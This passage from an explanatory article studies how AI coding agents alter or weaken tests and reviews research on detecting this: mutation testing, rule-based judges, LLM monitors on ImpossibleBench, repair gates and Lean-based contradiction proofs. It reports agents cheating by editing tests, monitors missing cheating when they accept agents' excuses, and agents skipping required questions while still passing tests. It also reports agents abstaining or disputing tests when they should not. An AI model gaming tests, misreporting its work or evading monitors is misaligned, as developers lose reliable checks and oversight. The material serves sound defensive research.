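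Egashira and colleagues measured the validity rate, the share of tests that passed on the correct program, and then calculated a mutation score using only those valid tests. The benchmark's own tests catch every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
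| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid tests equally often, but Astra's tests caught far more faults. Claude Opus 5's test missed a fault in which a program produced a command-completion script for the Zsh shell instead of the Elvish shell. The test passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands. A test that checks only that a price isn't zero has the same kind of weakness.

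Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program raised its share of valid tests to 98.4%, but raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Seeing the correct output helped the model write passing tests but did little to help it catch more faults. An agent that repairs a test by observing the program's output may likewise get the test to pass without making it better at catching faults.

The benchmark also gives a reason to take deleted tests seriously. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one of the benchmark's own tests caught the fault, so deleting that test would leave the fault undetected. Egashira and colleagues selected and refined the mutants to have this property, so an ordinary project's tests probably overlap more. They also note that their mutants need not resemble real faults, which makes the scores better for comparing models than for predicting how many bugs a project's tests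 would miss.

### Running the edited test on faulty code

A cheaper check uses a single fault that the test ought to catch. The reviewer removes the discount from a correct version of the shop and runs the edited test, which should fail. Running it on the correct version as well gives four possible results, for which Charoosaei and colleagues have names:

| Edited assertion | Correct shop, total 90 | Faulty shop, total 100 | Type of test |
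|---|---|---|---|
| `toBe(90)` | Passes | Fails | Fault-revealing |
| `toBeTruthy()` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `toBe(100)` | Fails | Passes | Fault-enforcing |
| `toBe(80)` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

If a repair loop runs the test only on the faulty shop, it accepts the weak and the fault-enforcing assertions and rejects the one that reveals the fault.

In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, 8% to 17% of the generated tests were fault-enforcing. Most of the others didn't help either. Depending on the project, 41% to 70% were weak, and 16% to 37% were invalid. In 92 of the 145 code changes, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test, so the problem wasn't limited to a few unusual changes.

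Between 37% and 57% of fault-enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error, compared with 3% to 9% of fault-revealing tests. In a SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that error. When a repaired test newly expects an error, the reviewer should therefore find out whether the error is intended. This check won't catch every fault-enforcing test, because they still outnumbered fault-revealing tests after the researchers excluded every test that expected an error.

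Other tests may not expose the mistake later. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the planted faults in the code as the projects developed and checked whether the developers' own tests caught them. Those tests caught the fault in 36% of the fault-enforcing cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, wrote new tests from code that was already faulty. An agent repairing the checkout test may do better because it can see that somebody once expected 90.

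Real faults are more convincing than planted ones, and a project's history usually contains some. If a developer once fixed a coupon bug, the version just before the fix is known to be faulty. *SWE-sweep* collected 4,068 bugs from such fixes. For each, at least one test had to fail without the fix, and all of the bug's tests had to pass with it, ten times in a row.

New tests are often incompatible with old code. In *SWE-sweep*, only about 13% of the fixes and tests that passed an initial screening could be applied to the chosen older version of their project, and an agent had to adapt some of those first. Putting the old fault back into the current program is often easier. Charoosaei and colleagues did this with their planted faults and found that the affected code had been rewritten in only 9% to 17% of cases.

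### Written rules for a language model

Running faulty versions takes time, so teams may want a language model to read the edits first. The judge from *SWE-sweep*, described earlier, has one of the more precise sets of instructions for this. It looks for contradictions, meaning cases where the old and the new assertion can't both be true for the same input and setup. Applied to the checkout test, the rules cover much less than weakening:

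| Edit | Contradiction under the rules? | Does it weaken the test? |
|---|---|---|
| `toBe(90)` becomes `toBe(100)` | Yes | Yes |
| The test expected an error and now expects a total | Yes | Yes |
| A stored output file now contains a different total | Yes | Yes |
| `toBe(90)` becomes `toBeTruthy()` | No | Yes |
| The agent deletes the test | No | Yes |
| The agent adds a skip marker | No | Yes |
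| The cart is now worth 90, and the test still expects 90 | No | Yes, in effect |
| The agent removes a skip marker | Yes | No |

The rules list tightened comparisons as harmless, along with the deletions, skip markers and changed inputs mentioned earlier, but they don't mention loosened comparisons. Under the definition, loosening `toBe(90)` to `toBeTruthy()` isn't a contradiction, because a total of 90 satisfies both. Removing a skip marker is a contradiction, because the marker recorded that the test wasn't expected to pass.

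These choices suit the judge's task of screening bug fixes that developers have already accepted. The benchmark must not require behavior that contradicts an existing test, and a deleted test can't create that conflict. A team that adapted the rules for test repair would have to add the missing forms of weakening. It should also have the judge send unclear edits to a person instead of accepting them.

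The judges seem consistent on the narrow question the rules do cover. Three models reached the same verdict on 98% of the candidates. Four of the paper's authors then reviewed 50 bugs from the finished benchmark and found no contradictions. But this sample contained only fixes that the models had accepted, so the review couldn't measure how often they rejected a good one. *SWE-sweep* also runs the existing tests on every fix and rejects any fix that breaks one.

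### Monitors that read the agent's work

A model can also review everything the agent did, including its reasoning and commands. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 the record of each cheating run from *ImpossibleBench* and asked whether the agent had cheated. They told the model to treat any change to a test as cheating, even if the test was wrong, and to answer "cheating" when unsure.

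On the contest problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files and most resemble ordinary software work, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%, even with instructions to lean towards suspicion.

Some of the misses came from accepting the agent's explanation. In the earlier database example, Opus 4 accepted the agent's appeal to backward compatibility because the new code supported both the old and the new option. It overlooked that the code gave the old option priority, which went against the task's instructions. A human or AI reviewer might do better by comparing the edit with the requirement before reading the agent's reasons.

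Zhong and colleagues also ran the monitors on 2,300 successful runs from the original SWE-bench tasks and 550 from the original contest problems. Most of the flagged runs they read did contain cheating, so they treat the share of runs flagged as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, whose true value is unknown.

A monitor's false positive rate matters a great deal when most repairs are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 repairs weaken a test, and a monitor catches 60% of these but also flags 5% of the good repairs. It would flag 30 bad repairs and about 48 good ones, so most of its alarms would be false, and it would miss the other 20 bad repairs.

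The published detection rates are also for a somewhat different task. They combine edited tests with tricks in the program code, and an ordinary file comparison already finds every edited test file. In test repair, the agent is allowed to edit the test, so flagging every edit as cheating would be useless. The monitor would have to judge whether the edited test now accepts something that the requirement forbids. Newer models may be better at this, but the *ImpossibleBench* results don't measure it.

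### Gates for accepting a repaired check

Repairs can also make a check too strict. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, dealt with both kinds of mistake in a system that repairs automatic checkers, the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. The system accepts a repaired checker only if it passes three gates:

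- A review looks for important checks that the repair has removed or weakened without an adequate replacement.
- A replay runs the checker on solutions already known to be legitimate, and all of them must pass.
- A fresh agent solves the task from the original instructions, without seeing the checker or a reference solution, and its solution must pass.

On 102 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5's ordinary attempts passed 93.1% of the time before any repairs. They passed 91.2% of the time after repairs with all three gates and 71.2% after repairs without them. The gates evidently stopped many repairs that would have made the tests reject legitimate work.

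The review has the opposite purpose, and its effect was less clear. Without it, ordinary attempts passed slightly more often (93.5%), but so did deliberate attempts to fool the checker. An attacker that could read the checker's code succeeded 66.3% of the time without the review and 63.1% with it. The review may therefore stop some loosened checks, though a difference of three points could be chance.

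Removing only the fresh solution barely changed the average for ordinary attempts, but Zeng and colleagues describe a case where it mattered. A repaired checker passed all 11 replays but no longer received a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fresh solution exposed the mistake, and the system corrected it.

The same gates would work for the checkout test. The replay would run the edited test on earlier versions of the shop that charged the right price. For the fresh solution, an agent that hasn't seen the test or the current code would write the discount calculation from the pricing rule. If the edited test expects 100 and the new calculation gives 90, somebody has to find out which is right. The fresh solution is especially useful when the team has no known-correct version of the shop. However, it depends on the written rule being up to date, and it can't expose a `toBeTruthy()`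 assertion, which accepts both totals.

### Combining the checks

The table shows the results of these checks on the checkout test, deduced from how each check works rather than measured on real repairs. The correct shop charges 90, and the faulty one ignores the coupon and charges 100. The planted faults are those in the first table of this section, and a test that doesn't run counts as missing the fault. "No score" means the test already fails on the correct shop, so mutation testing stops at its first step.

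In this example, running the edited test on the correct version of the shop and then planting faults in that version catches every weakened form of the test. Running the test on the single faulty version takes much less work and misses only the slightly loosened comparison, which still rejects a total of 100 but would accept 0. A reviewer could therefore start with one correct and one faulty version, and plant more faults when the edit changes the type of comparison.

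| Form of weakening | Correct shop | Faulty shop | Planted faults | *SWE-sweep*'s rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value copied, `toBe(100)` | Caught | Caught | No score | Caught |
| Snapshot regenerated with the wrong total | Caught | Caught | No score | Caught |
| Cart changed to goods worth 90 | Caught | Caught | No score | Missed |
| Very loose comparison, `toBeTruthy()` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
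| Slightly loose comparison, `toBeLessThan(95)` | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Assertion deleted, or its failure swallowed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Test deleted or skipped | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Stand-in pricing service that always returns 90 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Locator moved to an estimated price | Missed | Caught if the estimate still shows 90 | Caught if the faults change only the final price | Missed |

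## What should happen when the original assertion is wrong?

Comparing an edited test with the original assumes that the original assertion was correct. But it may have been wrong from the start, or become outdated, for example when a shop changed its prices. A rule that no agent may ever change an assertion would then keep the wrong assertion in place.

### The case against freezing

Tests become outdated when requirements change. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* cites earlier studies reporting that broken tests contribute to about a fifth of failures in software systems. If the shop has ended its discount, a test that still expects 90 raises a false alarm on every run, which makes real faults harder to notice.

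Freezing can also preserve a test that passes but no longer checks much. For *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues collected 314 code changes from ten Java projects for which developers had also updated the tests. One change altered how jsoup, a library for processing web pages, lays out its output. An existing test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the text. The developer improved the test by making it compare the formatted text, which a strict freeze would have blocked.

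An agent might not have proposed it either. Across seven combinations of agent and model, the average F1 score for finding such outdated but passing tests was about 36%. F1 combines the share of affected tests that an agent finds with the share of its choices that are right. Shang and colleagues attribute the low score to agents relying on test failures to identify which tests need work.

Some tests are wrong from the start. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even though OpenAI had created it to remove impossible tasks from an earlier version.

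Fixing a wrong assertion can mean weakening it, as in the earlier 1⅓ example. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* gives a real case from CPython, the standard version of Python. Two assertions required decimal results to match exactly, and they failed on some systems because the last digits differed. The obvious repair is to allow a small difference, but a program that blocks every loosened comparison would reject it.

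The most serious objection to locking tests is that a wrong assertion can lead an agent to damage correct code. In Biyani and Dvijotham's session-fixation example, described earlier, the agent deleted the call to `cycle_key()`, which gives the visitor a new session identifier. Locking the test file would rule out the less harmful option of editing the test, so the agent could make the test pass only by changing the program.

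### Freezing tests that a model wrote

Generated tests need particular care, because nobody may have checked their expected values. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to short Java and Python programs and had eight language models write new tests for the changed versions. One program counted distinct strings, and the change made it ignore the last one. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten different strings and expected "10", but the changed program printed "9".

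The models wrote 119,163 tests for programs whose behaviour had changed. Of these, 23,977 failed on the changed program, and 99% of the failing tests passed on the original. If a team froze such a test, an agent would have to undo the change to make it pass.

But whether the "10" is wrong depends on why the program changed. Haroon and colleagues treat the changed code as the new requirement, but the models received only the code, and a loop that skips its last item is a common programming mistake. If the change were an accident, the "10" would be right and the test would have caught a fault. Similarly, a test that still expects 90 after the coupon code disappears may be correct. The 99% figure therefore shows that generated assertions can match the familiar version of a program instead of the current one, but it doesn't show how many of those assertions a team should change.

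Another part of the experiment avoids this ambiguity. After changes that left a program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable, only 79% of the new tests passed. The rest failed even though the program still worked as before. Some of these failures may not be due to the changes, because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests had all passed. A second set would probably have done worse even on unchanged code.

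### Letting an agent dispute an assertion

These objections are strong against a freeze with no exceptions, but much weaker against one that allows changes with approval. The agent can then dispute an assertion and propose a new one, but it can't approve the change itself. If the shop has ended the discount, the correct change is delayed until it is approved. If the coupon is broken, the test still expects 90.

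An agent that finds a wrong assertion needs an acceptable way to finish without a passing test. The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the surrounding program kept waiting for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end their run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`.

On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Part of the benefit may come from keeping agents from repeatedly failing and retrying. In a separate comparison, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

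Asking for help was always the right choice on those tasks, so the lower cheating rates don't measure how often an agent would dispute a sound test. The agents solved slightly fewer of the original tasks when they could stop, which suggests they sometimes gave up when they shouldn't have.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, measured this trade-off for program code. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five models made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal for GPT-5.4 mini:

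| Instruction to GPT-5.4 mini | Left fixed code alone (correct) | Left partly fixed code alone (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Checking for the bug first didn't help until the instructions also said that doing nothing was acceptable. But that instruction made the agent more passive when the code still needed work. Longer reasoning made little difference. An agent repairing tests could make a similar mistake and dispute the asserted 90 instead of looking for the broken coupon. A team that lets its agent stop should therefore track how many of the agent's disputes reviewers reject.

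Agents don't always ask when they should, and test results won't reveal this. *The tests passed the patch still guessed* describes nine runs in which the benchmark's rules required the agent to ask before choosing between a local and a shared change. In five runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking and passed every test.

### Finding a wrong assertion before the agent starts

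To find contradictions in advance, *SpecGuard*, the system from Biyani and Dvijotham, uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Three agents, all running on the same language model, prepare the material:

1. The first agent reads the task description and the program, but not the tests. It writes a *specification*, a small Lean program that calculates the intended result for any input. Hiding the tests prevents a wrong assertion from influencing the specification.
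2. The second agent translates the assertions into Lean without correcting or judging them.
3. The third agent writes a connector, which gives the specification the input from each test and compares the result with the value the test demands. If the specification can't represent the test's situation, the connector must return no answer.
4. An ordinary program combines the three pieces, and Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the assertions.

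If it does, Lean has confirmed this statement:

¬∃ *f*. *Spec*(*f*) ∧ *Test*(*f*)

In words, no program *f* can satisfy both the specification and the translated tests.

One example comes from Django, a tool for building websites. Its date format `Y` should always show a year with four digits, so the year 1 becomes 0001. An altered test expects 001. A condensed version of the proof looks like this:

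```lean
def run (year : Nat) : String := padLeft (toString year) 4  -- description
def demand : String := "001"                                -- altered test
example : (run 1 == demand) = false := by decide            -- proof
```

`toString` turns the number 1 into the text "1", and `padLeft` adds zeros on the left until there are four characters, giving "0001", which differs from "001". `by decide` makes Lean calculate the comparison itself. Any program that follows the four-digit rule must return 0001 and fail the altered test. If the test still had the original 0001, there would be no contradiction to prove.

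### How often SpecGuard is right

Biyani and Dvijotham ran *SpecGuard* on 349 SWE-bench tasks, both with one test altered in each task and with the original tests. The last column gives the share of tasks with the original tests in which *SpecGuard* wrongly reported a contradiction.

| Model | Contradiction found | Contradiction proved | Wrongly cleared | No verdict | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
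| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

The second column includes the third. Where *SpecGuard* found a contradiction but did not prove it, it had run the specification and got a result that disagreed with the test.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the code and tests and judge each task directly, taking a majority vote of five judgments. This method found 60.2% of the contradictions, slightly more than *SpecGuard* with the same model, and had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%. But it never declined to give a verdict, so it wrongly cleared the other 39.8% of the altered tasks. *SpecGuard*'s advantage with this model is that it leaves uncertain cases open. If a team also sent those to a person, it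 would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but delay about 24% of the sound ones.

*SpecGuard*'s detection rate rose to between 74% and 89%, depending on the model, in the experiment mentioned earlier in which the second agent saw both the original and the altered test. That setup is closer to test repair, where a system can compare the original assertion with the agent's proposed replacement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a simpler version that wrote the specification in Python and produced no proof had a detection rate of 74.8%, compared with 73.9% for *SpecGuard*, at about the same cost. The proof therefore adds little to detection. Its main benefit is that anyone can check the last step without trusting the model.

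*SpecGuard* was less decisive on real projects. Of the 22 genuine conflicts that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from GitHub, it found nine and proved eight of those. It wrongly cleared one and gave no verdict on the other twelve. People had already reported these conflicts, and the set contained no sound tests, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a company would get on its own code.

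### When a valid proof gives the wrong answer

Lean checks the translations, not the original description and test. Suppose the first agent overlooks the coupon rule and writes a specification in which every customer pays full price. For the cart worth 100, the specification gives 100 and the test expects 90. Lean can correctly prove that they contradict each other, even though the test is right. If somebody then changed the 90 to 100 because of that proof, the test would no longer catch the broken coupon.

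One person with Lean experience examined 60 of the proofs, 15 from each model. The reviewer judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. All 30 proofs from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3.

In one spurious proof, the task required that saving a picture succeed, but the altered test required an error. The connector reported a failure without checking what the test required. The verdict was right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof even if the test had been correct. All 60 proofs came from altered tasks, so the review doesn't show how often *SpecGuard* produces a convincing proof against a sound test.

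The 51 tasks mentioned earlier pose another problem because their descriptions don't settle whether the tests are wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham consider no verdict the right result for these tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol still produced a proof in 32% of its runs on them. The benchmark counts those runs as successes because the tests were in fact wrong, even though the descriptions didn't justify that conclusion.

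Translation is easier for short, self-contained problems. On 187 of them, 180 generated specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones. Tests that depend on prepared data, such as the checkout test with its `cart` fixture, are much harder to translate. In SWE-bench tasks of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the contradiction in 25% of runs and gave an incorrect verdict in 27%. *SpecGuard* also covers only behaviour that it can express as inputs and results, which excludes timing faults.

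Like the fresh solution described earlier, the method depends on an up-to-date description. If the shop has ended the discount but its written rule still gives 10% off, *SpecGuard* would treat the old value of 90 as correct.

### Can an agent's own claim be trusted?

Most agents will report that a test is wrong without proving it. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) found the message "The test was wrong. Rewriting." seven times in a single build. The agent had written both the program and the tests, so some of its tests probably were wrong. One test was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish, but it never made the operations compete.

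Zilberfeld points out that only the test run gives a repeatable result. The agent's judgment about what caused the failure is hidden and may change the next day. The program, the test or both may be at fault, and the replacement test may be wrong too. He admits that he usually looks only at whether the tests pass, and calls this a bet rather than trust. His seven messages don't show how often the agent was right, because he doesn't report checking each one against a requirement.

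Research on program code gives some reason to doubt such claims. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two models repeatedly look for bugs in solutions to programming-contest problems. The models couldn't run tests or see earlier versions. The researchers then used hidden tests to calculate two rates for each round of editing:

- The *repair rate* is the share of incorrect programs that become correct.
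- The *damage rate* is the share of correct programs that become incorrect.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with a correct program and made one small edit at a time, its damage rate was 29% and its repair rate was 6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 42% and 4%. The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, starting program and randomness setting. Sometimes a model kept adding and removing the same changes.

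These are small, older models, and the experiment concerns programs, not tests. A current agent that can run the code and read the requirements should do better. But Gloaguen and colleagues found unnecessary edits by stronger models with working tools, so the tendency to find something to fix isn't limited to weak models.

A model can also give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the explanations five models gave when they had rightly judged a program faulty. The explanations described the visible symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of problems. In the checkout example, the symptom is that the page shows 100 instead of 90. Deciding whether the code lost the coupon or the shop ended the discount requires identifying the cause, which these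 models did less reliably.

Some tests are wrong, so an agent's claim that an assertion is incorrect is worth reading. But a reviewer should treat it like a bug report from an unknown user and ask for evidence before changing anything.

### What a request to change an assertion should contain

Asking for evidence also helps agents that receive complaints. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents edited files after more than half of mistaken complaints about their work. In a modified version, agents wrote down what they had tested before they read a complaint, and could then ask for a concrete failing case. These changes reduced unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%. It makes sense to ask for the same evidence when an agent complains about a test.

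If the shop has ended its discount, a useful request could contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeatable result | The test expected 90 and received 100 in three runs, and last passed on Monday's version |
| Cause | Tuesday's change removed the coupon calculation |
| Source of the new value | A dated notice from the pricing team that coupons no longer apply |
| Worked case | A cart worth 100, with a coupon entered, now costs 100 |
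| Proposed edit | `toBe(90)` becomes `toBe(100)`, with no other changes |
| What the test would stop catching | A shop that wrongly ignores a valid coupon |
| Remaining doubt | The notice doesn't mention coupons that customers have already received |

The source matters most because, if a programmer had removed the coupon calculation by accident, the agent could still fill in the same test result, cause and proposed edit, but it could not point to a pricing decision. Neither the program's current output nor a comment the agent wrote itself counts as a source. Without a source, the request should become a report of a possible fault in the program.

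Sometimes the agent can't tell whether the assertion or the code is right. The instructions that Biyani and Dvijotham gave their judging model suggest that the agent should then report the exact behaviour it couldn't determine, the evidence it would need, what it tried, and why that didn't settle the matter. "The coupon rule doesn't mention delivery charges" gives a reviewer something specific to answer, unlike "not enough information".

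The test should keep running while the request is open so that the failure stays visible, rather than being skipped as with Playwright's healer. If the pricing team approves the request, the system should apply only the edit they saw and then run the test again.

### The cost in reviewers' time

Suppose 100 tests fail in a week, 20 of them because they are out of date, in line with the older estimate. If the agent disputes all 20 and also wrongly disputes one in ten of the others, reviewers get 28 requests, which take 4 hours and 40 minutes at ten minutes each. Eight of the requests would be mistaken, and approving those without reading them would hide whatever the tests had caught.

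Ten minutes may also be too little. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* examined more than 2,500 cases in which developers changed a program and its tests together, and 70.9% of the broken tests called several changed methods. Of the 500 cases the researchers selected for their benchmark, 12.6% involved more than 100 changed Java files. A reviewer working alone could spend most of the ten minutes finding the cause, so the agent should find it before sending the request.

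*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' pull requests took longer to complete when they contained tests. Those pull requests also tended to be larger, so the tests may not have caused the delay. Either way, a disputed assertion is easier to review in its own small pull request than among hundreds of changed lines of code.

Grouping the requests can save more time than shortening them. If ending the discount breaks 20 tests, the pricing team needs to answer only one question about the rule, instead of one about each number. Someone still has to check that each new value follows from the answer, because one of the tests may have failed for a different reason.
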